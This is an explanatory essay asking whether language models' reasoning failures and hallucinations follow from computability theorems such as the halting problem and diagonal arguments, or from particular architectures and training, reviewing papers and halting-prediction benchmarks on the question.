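# Are language models' failures of reasoning imposed by the limits of computation, or do they belong to particular systems?

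## What "cannot reason" and "cannot be corrected" can mean

A language model is a program, trained on text, that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text and uses them to write one piece at a time. The models behind ChatGPT and its rivals solve competition problems in mathematics but fail at riddles that most people find easy, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue from theorems about computation, the oldest from the 1930s, that no language model can ever reason properly or be free of error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for instance, attributes false outputs to "intrinsic computational and statistical limits". Others blame particular designs and ways of using the models. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that a language model with unlimited memory can carry out any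 computation, and concludes that the failures in the literature do not come from inherent computational limits.

Both sides have proofs, which need not contradict each other. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "reason" and "correct", and over how strong a "cannot" the mathematics supports.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might rate "be" the most probable (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

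Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which start out arbitrary, to improve the network's predictions. In a transformer, each token enters as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention revises each list by mixing in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" can take in information from "class". One run of the network from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network performs the same number of successive steps for each token, however hard the question is.

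A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers discovered the method in 2022, when they found that worked examples, or just a request to "think step by step", improved answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, companies have trained models to write such steps without being asked. Because each forward pass can build on what earlier passes wrote, the number of successive steps can grow with the length of the writing. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve multi-step problems that no single forward pass can solve. It therefore matters a great deal whether a theorem about "transformers" concerns one forward pass or the whole loop.

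### What a program can compute

The theorems describe computation using the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* shows one adding 3 and 4. The tape holds four 1s, a 0, and five 1s, because each number is written with one extra 1 so that zero can have a mark too. The machine erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, and erases one more 1. This leaves eight 1s, which stand for 7.

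A function is computable if some program computes it correctly for every input in finite time. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and no time limit, so some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can compute. Nobody can prove it in the ordinary way, because "any step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion, but no counterexample is known.

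Some problems lie outside even this generous definition. An undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop running. Undecidability applies only to the class as a whole, because any single question in it is answered correctly by either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no".

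### Senses of "reason"

Suppose a teacher asks for 17 × 24 and a pupil answers 408. She may be good at getting right answers to problems she has not seen before. She may have worked through long multiplication without a mistake. Or she may understand why long multiplication gives the product. People call all three "reasoning", but a pupil can do one without doing all of them.

Most tests of language models measure whether a model reaches correct conclusions on new problems. The problems have to be new because a model might otherwise reproduce an answer from its training text.

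A model can reach a correct answer without following a valid procedure. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries that a model may rely on some surface regularity that will not hold elsewhere. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between transitions tied to particular words, such as putting "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", and general rules, such as inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", whatever *p* and *q* are about. One system can have both, so a wrong answer does not always show that the general rule is missing. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models form a general mechanism for syllogisms, which conflicting factual knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override. A well-written chain of thought does not show that a model follows a valid procedure, either. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona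 State University replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop.

In the most demanding sense, to reason is to grasp why a conclusion follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing understanding, quotes Jonathan Lear, who reads Aristotle as holding that a person who truly knows a thing must also "grasp its cause or explanation". The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they do not reason on accounts like his, even if they score well on reasoning tests.

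Theorems about computation apply much more directly to some of these senses than to others. They concern which outputs a program can produce for which inputs, not how it produces them. A proof that no program computes a certain function therefore limits which correct conclusions programs can reach. It also limits valid procedures, since a procedure that always gave the right answer would be a program that computes the function. It has no bearing on grasping reasons without a further theory of what grasping is, and any conclusion would then depend mostly on that theory.

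### Senses of "cannot be corrected"

The claim that errors are uncorrectable is similarly loose. It can mean that some error always remains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* defends this version, arguing that for every model in a list that includes every stage of every model's training, someone can construct an input on which that model errs. This is a much weaker claim than that some single input makes every model err. Every edition of a dictionary lacks some word in use, but the editors can add any word you show them to the next edition. Similarly, a proof that some error always remains doesn't rule out fixing every error that anyone finds, or errors being so rare that nobody encounters one.

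Others mean that a model cannot repair its own errors. Lewandowski and colleagues' list of standard sceptical claims includes one from 2023 that language models cannot correct mistakes in their own reasoning without outside feedback. This claim is about a model in use, with its weights fixed. It could be true even of a model whose makers easily fix the same mistakes by further training, or whose users run its answers through a separate checking program.

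The remaining version of the claim is that no retraining removes the errors. To establish this for a particular kind of error, you have to show either that every setting of the weights produces it or that no feasible amount of training finds settings that avoid it. A list of an earlier model's failures doesn't show either of these, and neither does the proof that some error or other always remains.

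### Grades of "cannot"

Claims of impossibility differ in how much they rule out, and so in what an engineer would have to change to escape them.

| The claim | What it covers | What would get round it |
|---|---|---|
| No program can | Every computing device, with any amount of time and memory | Nothing, if the Church-Turing thesis holds |
| No efficient program can | Every program that must finish in feasible time on the hardest inputs | Easier inputs, or approximate answers |
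| No program learned from feasible data can | Every learner with a limited supply of examples | Richer data, more built-in structure, or a program written by hand |
| No system of this architecture can | Every setting of the weights in one design | Another design, or another way of running the same one |
| This system does not | One trained model, as somebody tested it | A better prompt, more training, or the next version |

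The top row covers what Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, calls "absolute limitations of computing agents", which are established by results about Turing machines together with Turing's thesis. The next row is narrower. As Mundici and Sieg (1998) explain in *Computability theory*, computability sets no limits on time or space, so computer science also needs the notion of feasibility to pick out the functions whose values anyone can actually determine.

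The rows are ranked by breadth, but a row does not necessarily imply the one below it. For example, a limit on learning need not be a limit on architecture. Some setting of a transformer's weights might compute a function even though no feasible training could find that setting from examples.

Writers often confuse the grades. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) lists four constraints that it says derive from the architecture: the lack of look-ahead within a single forward pass, the computation that attention requires (which grows with the square of the text's length), the claim that models learn correlations between tokens and no causal model of the world, and the halting problem. The first two are properties of a particular design. The claim about causal models is a disputed interpretation of what training produces, and the halting problem limits every program, whatever its design. The paper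 also infers too much from the halting problem when it claims that for some well-formed questions no finite prompt yields a correct answer. Undecidability applies to classes of questions, and for any single yes-or-no question, a prompt that contains the right answer will usually work.

More often, people slip from a claim low in the table to one higher up. For example, in 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller observed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, a larger model of the same general kind, appeared the same year and could do such sums.

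### Guerzhoy's taxonomy

That example comes from Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts the best-known sceptical arguments by the computational limit each one invokes. The ability in question is "human-level language generation", which Guerzhoy concedes is hard to define. A sceptic may hold that it is uncomputable; that it is computable but intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast to be practical; that it is tractable but unlearnable from feasible amounts of data; that language models lack the representational capacity for it; or that it is not a computational process at all, so expecting it of a program is a category error. Guerzhoy splits the claims about computability and tractability into definite and "may be" versions, because a definite claim needs a proof while the hedged one is a conjecture.

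Some familiar arguments fall into unexpected categories. Calling language models "stochastic parrots" likens them to n-gram models, which predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words. No n-gram model can add two arbitrary integers, so Guerzhoy treats the comparison as an argument about capacity. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem appears to be about computability but is often a category-error argument. Gary Marcus's claim that language requires symbolic reasoning, which neural networks cannot do, is about capacity if he means current architectures and about intractability if he means every neural network at any scale. Yann LeCun's complaint that language models have no model of the world also sounds like a point about capacity. Guerzhoy classes it as a claim about learnability, because large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms and the open question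 is whether training on text would produce a world model.

His main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments reduce in this way to claims about learnability. This depends partly on how he classifies them. When a critic writes that models do not encode some mechanism, Guerzhoy by default reads this as a claim about learning, and a reader who thought the critic meant the architecture would get a different count. The default is still reasonable, and it usefully places the burden of proof on the critic. Someone who accepts that a network could in principle hold a world model, but denies that any training on text will produce one, is making a claim about data and learning that needs its own support.

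Guerzhoy also identifies an in-between class: arguments that appear to be about contingent limitations but would, if correct, establish fundamental ones that nobody has yet proved. LeCun's argument seems to fit. It reads like an engineer's remark about today's systems, but if it held for every model trained on text, at every scale, it would amount to a theorem about learning that does not yet exist. Guerzhoy considers even the arguments he can state precisely far from proof, usually because cognitive science cannot yet specify the human ability in question or because a theorem about the worst case does not settle the usual cases. He makes this point at length about one published proof that human-level AI is unlearnable.

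### Proof, test, and what could have been otherwise

Whether a limit is known by proof or by testing does not settle whether it is permanent or accidental. The reason comes from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Saul Kripke. *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (Speaks, 2011) sets out the passages in which he separates two ideas that earlier authors had treated as one. A truth is a priori if people can know it without relying on experience, and it is necessary if things could not have been different.

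Kripke's example of nine and the number of planets applies here. Nine is odd and could not have been even. The number of planets was nine by the count of his day, but it could have been eight, which is even. "Nine" refers to the same number in every possible situation, whereas "the number of planets" refers to however many planets there are in that situation. A theorem that a transformer of a given depth cannot do some task in one forward pass is like "nine is odd". It is about that design, and no progress in engineering will make it false. "Language models cannot do this task" is more like "the number of planets is odd", because "language models" refers to whatever companies happen to build, and they could have built, or may yet build, something else. The theorem is necessarily true and its proof is a priori, but the claim that it applies to the models people use is contingent and can be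 known only from evidence about those models.

The opposite confusion is also possible. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, remarks that the results of AI development are, in philosophers' terms, generally a priori. Given a machine's structure and training, including the training data and any random choices made along the way, someone with enough time could in principle calculate how it will behave. In practice people have to build the system to find out, because a full simulation would be no different from the system itself. The data and random choices could have been different, but a test can still reveal something that was bound to happen given those details. Kripke's own example, which Karl Adam discusses in a prize essay, is a computer that calculates whether a number is prime. Someone who reads the result off the screen learns a necessary truth by experience.

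Researchers can therefore settle less by pure argument, before a model is trained, than Rothschild's remark might suggest. Millière and Buckner allow that complexity theory yields provable bounds on transformers. But they warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else and so cannot reason. The training objective shapes the model but does not fully describe it, and later training usually adds other objectives. They conclude that researchers have to examine the trained model to answer most questions about its abilities.

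### The form of the argument

An argument from a theorem to the conclusion that language models cannot reason needs three premises. The limit premise is that no system in a certain class can do a certain task. The membership premise is that language models, as people run them, belong to that class. The requirement premise is that reasoning requires the task. Together these premises imply the conclusion, but the theorem supplies only the limit premise.

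Suppose a pocket calculator can hold and display only whole numbers of up to eight digits, and someone argues from this limit that it cannot do arithmetic. The product of 12,345 and 67,891 is 838,114,395, which has nine digits, so the calculator cannot display it. The limit premise is beyond dispute, because it follows from the number of digit positions and needs no testing.

Whether the calculator belongs to the class that the limit premise describes depends on how people use it. With a pencil and paper, its owner can multiply 67,891 by 12,345, although the product has too many digits for the calculator. She multiplies 67,891 by 12 and gets 814,692, which stands for thousands. She then multiplies 67,891 by 345 and gets 23,422,395, which just fits. On paper, she splits this into 23,422 thousands and 395. She uses the calculator to add 814,692 and 23,422, then writes 395 after the sum, 838,114,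 to get the full product, 838,114,395. The calculator has not changed, but the calculator and paper together do not belong to the class.

The requirement premise depends on what counts as doing arithmetic. A shopkeeper who never meets a nine-digit sum will say that the calculator does arithmetic perfectly well. A purist may insist that arithmetic means multiplying every pair of numbers, but no physical device or person can do that, so the argument no longer shows anything special about calculators. Whether the failure can be corrected also depends on what is meant. Adding a ninth digit fixes this failure but leaves longer products out of reach, so the manufacturer can remove any given failure but not all of them. It also matters whether the calculator shows a wrong number or an error sign when it runs out of digits, because with an error sign it fails without stating anything false.

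For language models, the membership premise is the main difficulty, and the chain of thought serves as the paper. The strongest result comes from Lewandowski and colleagues, who took a very simple rule system that can imitate any Turing machine and searched for a prompt that would make Meta's Llama 4 model execute it. With randomness switched off, the model carried out all 1,857 rules correctly. It can therefore run any program, provided that its output can accumulate in a string of unlimited length and its reading window slides along that string. Real models stop at a maximum length, as real computers run out of memory, so the result describes an idealised way of running them. Under that idealisation, it refutes any argument that places the model and its accumulated output, taken together, in a class of weaker machines.

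It does not show that the models reason. The same paper reports that networks with random weights, which cannot write a sentence, also pass the test once they exceed a minimum size and a suitable encoding of the symbols has been found for them. An ability that untrained networks share is not enough to count as reasoning. The conclusion that reported failures cannot reflect inherent limits holds only for limits on what the loop can compute in principle. It does not rule out limits on what a model learns or on what it does with an ordinary question. A system that can run any program is also subject to the theorems about all programs, so using this result to take language models out of the architecture row of the table puts them in the top row.

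*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) is one of the few papers that state their membership premise openly. It treats a language model that has fixed weights and always chooses the most likely token as a formal system that rewrites strings of symbols. It acknowledges that its theorem about undecidable propositions applies only if that system is expressive enough.

The requirement premise gets even less attention, although it is often the easiest to doubt. One popular version is that reasoning must proceed by manipulating symbols according to rules. Kempt and Lavie (2026) deny this in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, arguing that current models show it to be unnecessary for many reasoning tasks. If the task in the limit premise is to answer every question in an undecidable class, the requirement premise would have to be that anyone who cannot do this does not reason.

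## Undecidable problems and the proof that every model must err

Theorems about undecidable problems have the widest reach, since they limit every program, not just language models. Since 2024, several papers have used them to argue that every language model must produce false outputs, regardless of its design or training. Most of the mathematics is sound, but it implies much less about the questions people actually ask than the papers' titles suggest.

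### The halting problem

We can easily tell that a program counting down from ten to zero will stop, and that one adding 1 to a number with no stopping rule will run forever. Other short programs are much harder to judge. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove or disprove the conjecture since 1742.

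The halting problem is to write one checker that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program will stop. To prove that this is impossible, suppose such a checker, H, exists. We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H reports that it would stop, D loops forever, and if H reports that it would run forever, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports D will do. H is wrong about D in either case, so no checker is right about every program.

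The program that a checker gets wrong depends on the checker. D contains a copy of H, and a different checker may well classify D correctly. For instance, if H answers "stops" for D, then D runs forever, so even a checker that answers "runs forever" for every program is right about D.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour (as opposed to their text) that some programs have and others lack. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gives memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among its examples. A language model that has fixed weights and always picks the most likely token is also a program, so it cannot answer every halting question correctly.

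### Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's three theorems

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a similar construction to argue that language models must hallucinate, which normally means presenting something false as an answer. They define a language model as any program that takes a string of symbols, always finishes, and returns a string. They assume a computable function f that gives the only correct output, f(s), for every string s. Training gives the model pairs (s, f(s)) one at a time, and each new pair puts the model into a new state. Under their definition, a model hallucinates with respect to f if every state differs from f on at least one string. To avoid hallucinating, a model must reach a state, after finitely many examples, that matches f on every string.

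Theorem 1 is about any collection of models that a program can list one after another. Xu and colleagues place all current models in such a collection because their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and a program can list all the programs with that property. Number the states of all the listed models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and number all possible strings s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The proof then defines the correct answers by

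f(sᵢ) = Δ(hᵢ(sᵢ)),

where Δ is any computable rule that returns a string different from the one it receives. State number i is therefore wrong about string number i, and every state on the list is wrong about something. Georg Cantor used this kind of argument in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mathematicians call it diagonalisation, because the construction contradicts the entries on the diagonal of a table.

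Here is a small version with three models, three questions and whole numbers as answers. Δ adds 1, and the diagonal entries are in bold.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 answers | **4** | 7 | 4 |
| Model 1 answers | 5 | **7** | 2 |
| Model 2 answers | 4 | 8 | **3** |
| Correct answer, Theorem 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Correct answer, Theorem 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Under Theorem 1, the correct answer to Question 0 is 5 because Model 0 output 4. For the same reason, Model 1 gets Question 1 wrong and Model 2 gets Question 2 wrong. But each model also gets one question right, and each question has a model that answers it correctly.

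Theorem 2 shows that every model in the list makes infinitely many errors. The correct answer to Question i must now differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to i. In the last row of the table, it is one more than the largest of those answers. For Question 2, the models' answers are 4, 2 and 3, so the correct answer is 5. Model 0 is now wrong about all three questions, and Model 1 is wrong about Questions 1 and 2. The construction guarantees only that Model 2 is wrong about Question 2, though Model 2 also happens to be wrong about Question 0. If the table went on forever, Model 0 would be wrong about every question, Model 1 about every question from Question 1 onwards, and so on.

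Training on f's correct answers does not help, because of how the proof numbers the states. State i has been trained on at most the first i pairs, those for s₀ to sᵢ₋₁, so its training never includes sᵢ.

Theorem 3 applies the first two theorems to any single model and its training states, rather than to a list of models. For every model, therefore, there is some computable f on which it errs infinitely often. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world by changing the architecture, training or prompt, and they add a corollary that no model can eliminate its own hallucination.

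### From the theorems to real questions

According to a footnote in the paper, the f in Theorem 3 differs from model to model. The theorem therefore does not identify a question every model must miss, or even a function every model must get wrong somewhere. Since f is computable, some program reproduces it perfectly, and that program counts as a language model under the paper's definition.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* claims to prove that every model must err by putting all of them on one list. It argues that a program can list the computable models because there are only countably many. But countability means only that a numbering exists, and there may be no program that produces it. No program can list exactly the programs that always finish. If one could, f would also be computable, so it would be on the list, say at number n. Since f is defined to differ from the nth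 program on sₙ, it would have to differ from itself there, which is impossible.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single set of correct answers can make every model err on infinitely many inputs, but no program can compute those answers. A computable set of correct answers can make every model in a limited collection err, but not every possible model.

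The paper's standard of correctness is also strict. One of its sample questions is whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the only correct output is "Fish.", so a model that wrote "A fish" would be hallucinating. This strictness is not essential, because Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable answers to each question and their theorem still holds. The impossibility result depends on requiring a model to make no errors over infinitely many strings, all but finitely many of which are longer than anything a person will ever type.

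Xu and colleagues apply their theorems to actual models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real world. This works only if people ask models questions whose correct answers follow one of the functions that models must get wrong, and the proof gives no reason to think they do. In the table, 5 is the correct answer to Question 0 only because Model 0 answered 4, whereas the capital of France does not depend on any model's answer.

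A few real questions work like the table. If you ask a model "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and insist on a yes or a no, either answer will be wrong, though another model can still correctly predict which one it will give. In a case that sounds more ordinary, Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is a computable ordering of strings that it gets wrong on pairs it has not seen. They compare such orderings to film rankings and the dates of events. But this ordering is also chosen to contradict a particular model, and the order of real events is not.

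Most of the hallucinations that people complain about probably occur on problems that a model can compute, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for such hallucinations. For example, Suzuki's slides for a lecture on his paper illustrate hallucination with a chatbot's mistake about the lifts at a Hong Kong station exit. A short list of lifts would have been enough to answer correctly.

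The paper is less clear about abstaining. Under its formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else. But in their discussion, Xu and colleagues say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true, but that formal world may not match the real one.

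They also say that Theorem 3 does not apply to a model with outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, because the model has information about f that did not come from training examples. Whether this is right depends on the outside source. A model combined with a fixed database and a calculator is still a program, so someone can construct a new f that it gets wrong. If the source gives the correct answer for any f, the construction fails, because the model can repeat that answer. Real search engines are somewhere in between. They cannot answer every possible question, but they contain information about our world, and users only need answers that are correct in our world.

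Xu and colleagues also present it as a direct corollary that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control. But Theorem 3 assumes only that a language model is a program that always finishes, so the same reasoning would also rule out aircraft autopilots. There may be good reasons to keep language models away from such decisions, but this theorem does not provide one.

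### Arguments that start from the halting problem

The halting problem avoids one of these objections, because whether a program stops does not depend on any model's output. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) base their argument on it in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. They also use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and two related undecidable problems: whether a machine accepts a given input, and whether it accepts any input. They claim that every stage of a model's work, from compiling the training data to generating the text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. They call this "structural hallucination" and hold that better architecture, data or fact-checking cannot eliminate it. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues also connect a model's ability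 to detect its own hallucinations with the halting problem.

Undecidability does not support the claim about probabilities. It implies that a given program fails on some input, but not that this input ever comes up, or that the program has some chance of failing on every other input. Whether a task is undecidable also depends on which inputs it includes. To prove a task undecidable, you show that anyone who could do it in every case could also solve the halting problem. This proof works only if the task includes questions about arbitrary programs, and working out what a customer wants from a refund request normally doesn't.

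*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, has a similar argument and the same gap. It argues that a model cannot perfectly classify what users intend, because a perfect classifier would decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine accepts its input. It also reports that the halting problem for language models is undecidable, so a model cannot determine how many tokens it will write. That may hold for an idealised model with unlimited output. Any real service has a maximum output length, so its model always stops, and running it shows where.

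The survey also claims that every sufficiently complex system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and that these inevitably lead to hallucinations. But a model does not have to declare such a statement true or false. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. A model asked whether it is true can acceptably answer that those axioms do not settle it.

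Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the argument more carefully in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*. They treat a language model as a program that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and distinguish three boundaries.

One argument adapts the diagonal construction to probabilities. It assigns each model a question and defines the model's most probable answer to that question as wrong. A confident model then errs on the question with high probability, but the error probability guaranteed for every model is at most one divided by the number of possible outputs. If an output can be any string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰.

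Their argument from the halting problem is stronger. If a model misjudged only finitely many programs, a table could list those programs with the correct verdicts. The table only has to exist, so nobody needs to know which programs are in it. Checking the table first and using the model for every other program would give a perfect halting checker, which is impossible. Every model therefore fails on infinitely many halting questions, whose correct answers do not depend on the model.

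The remaining boundary is storage, because a model of finite size cannot hold an unlimited amount of text that has no pattern to compress. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a request to recite a paragraph from page 78 of *1984* word for word. Any modern model could easily store a single paragraph, and their proof shows only that a model cannot store every paragraph of every book. That limit applies to any finite memory and has nothing to do with undecidability.

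They then propose two ways around this result. The first is to let the model look things up in an outside source, which they represent as an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some kind, which can include undecidable questions. They prove that a model that copies its oracle's answers never hallucinates on questions the oracle can answer. This is true by definition, but document search is not an oracle. In their experiment, Mistral-7B, a small model, used a search system to answer questions about invented scientific facts. It got about 98.6% right, and its robustness score was 76.5% when they corrupted 15% of the data.

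The second way out is continual learning, in which the model keeps updating its weights with new information. This raises the limit on what it stores, but the updated model is still a program, so it still cannot solve the halting problem. Shi and colleagues make the same point about bigger models, arguing that a larger Turing machine is still a Turing machine. In the experiment, the model reached about 81.0% accuracy with continual learning alone and lost 12.4% on a test of older knowledge. With search and learning combined, it reached about 96.5% and lost only 1.1%.

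They also recommend that a system recognise when a task is beyond it and say so, which they call "principled abstention". The halting theorem allows this, because it rules out a checker that always answers correctly, but not one that sometimes abstains and is correct whenever it answers.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Even a model that answers every question may rarely be wrong, although it errs on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues measure hallucination by the probability that a question drawn at random from those users ask gets an unacceptable answer. That probability can be very small even when the set of questions the model gets wrong is infinite.

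Suppose that the lengths of users' questions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that a question has length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Half of all questions then have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that a model is right about every question of length 20 or less and wrong about every longer one. It is wrong about infinitely many questions. The probability that a user asks one of them is

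2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²² + 2⁻²³ + … = 2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. A service that answered a million questions a day would make about one mistake a day.

Suzuki and colleagues' main theorem is that training can always achieve this kind of result. Given enough training examples, there is less than one chance in a thousand that the model will err on more than one question in a million, and the same is true for any other two tolerances, however small. This holds whatever the correct answers are, even if no program can compute them. But the theorem assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as users' questions, and that the answers in them are always acceptable.

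The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in its training data, looks up each new question, and returns an empty string if the question is not there. There are only finitely many short questions, so with enough data it will have seen nearly all the ones that come up. Long questions are rare enough to ignore. The proof therefore shows that diagonal arguments cannot explain why a model errs often. It does not show that reasoning models are possible, because nobody would say that the Rote Memorizer reasons.

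But no company will ever have enough data or memory for the Rote Memorizer. If the questions in the example use 26 letters and a space, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁸ possible questions of up to 20 characters, and the Rote Memorizer has to store all of them. If questions of the same length are equally likely, any particular question of length 20 comes up about once in 4 × 10³⁴ questions.

A better program does not avoid this in general. Suzuki and colleagues prove that if you assume nothing about the correct answers, every learning method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions it must handle. They also show that for any method and any number of examples, there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which the trained model has at least a one-in-three chance of getting at least a quarter of the questions wrong.

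They stress that this does not mean real models need such quantities, because real language has patterns that a model can exploit. That seems right, since language models answer many questions they have never seen, but it is an observation about language and not part of their theorem. Their result suggests that frequent errors are due to data, algorithms and running time rather than computability, but it does not show that anyone can fix those problems in practice.

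The probability of error is small for the usual mix of questions, but someone looking for a model's mistakes will ask a different mix. A model that is almost never wrong in ordinary use may be wrong about most of that person's questions.

### Language models on the halting problem itself

If undecidability held language models back, they should do worst on the halting problem. Sultan and colleagues tested this on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). The models had to say whether each program stops on every possible input, and about two thirds of the programs do. For a program that does not, the model also had to supply a witness, a description of an endless run that a separate program can check.

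Wrong answers lose far more points than correct ones earn. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a correct "does not terminate" earns 1 if the witness is valid and 0 if it is not. "Unknown" earns 0. Calling a terminating program non-terminating loses 16 points, and calling a non-terminating program terminating loses 32. A model should therefore answer "terminates" only if it is more than about 94% sure, because below that "unknown" scores better on average.

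To make use of this, Sultan and colleagues took ten answers from each model for each program, and counted a verdict only if all ten agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 this way and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the specialised tool that won the competition, did better. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without training in extended chains of thought, scored 546 with the voting and −5,145 without it. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, went from 225 to 2,895 with voting, which means that much of its score came from recording "unknown" when its answers disagreed.

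The halting theorem applies equally to GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it cannot explain why one scored nearly 3,000 points more than the other.

The witnesses were much worse than the verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly classified a program as non-terminating, its witness was valid only 41.4% of the time. The invalid witnesses were all well formed, but the checker rejected the runs they described. So GPT-5 often reached the correct conclusion without producing a valid proof of it, at least in the form that the competition requires. That form and the length of the programs seem to account for part of this. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid witness at the first attempt 80% of the time. When it could instead write a formula for the inputs that make a program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero", the formula was exactly right 87% of the time.

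The comparison with the specialised tools is rough. The models were not official entrants, and generating ten answers per program with a large model used far more computation than the 15 minutes of processor time allowed for each tool. The programs are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but Sultan and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables made no difference to the results.

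None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem, because the theorem concerns all programs and the benchmark has only 2,328. A table listing the correct verdict for each would get a perfect score. People also usually write programs that stop for a reason they can understand, such as a counter that goes down to zero. Sultan and colleagues note that the benchmark grew out of contributions from the research community and was not designed to be adversarial. The program D from Turing's proof would have to contain a complete copy of the model it was meant to prove wrong, and the benchmark has no such program. PROTON, which ranked first, is itself a program, so the theorem applies to it too.

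The theorem holds only for programs that can use unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, so a checker could in principle follow each run until the program stops or repeats a state. There are usually far too many states to do this in practice, but that makes the problem impractical rather than undecidable.

Newer models still make mistakes on small programs of this kind. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 SV-COMP tasks, 100 on termination and the rest on other faults such as misuse of memory. The models had to give only a verdict, without a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly confirmed 98.3% of the programs that had the desired property and caught 92.0% of those that did not, but it caught 77.7% of the faulty programs that were 101 to 200 lines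 long. Four models caught fewer than half of the faulty programs.

One program in their test repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches 0. An odd number gets to 1, and the next subtraction would make it negative. The variable cannot hold negative numbers, so it wraps round to a very large odd number, and the subtraction continues forever. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights, identified the wrapping but incorrectly concluded that the number must eventually reach 0. A checker could settle this case by following the values until one repeats, so undecidability does not explain the mistake.

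*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with such mistakes by having a separate verifier check the model's work. Its system, RAINFALL, uses a language model to propose a ranking function, a quantity that decreases with every pass through a loop and cannot decrease forever, so any loop that has one must stop. If the proposal fails the check, the system sends the reasons back to the model for another try.

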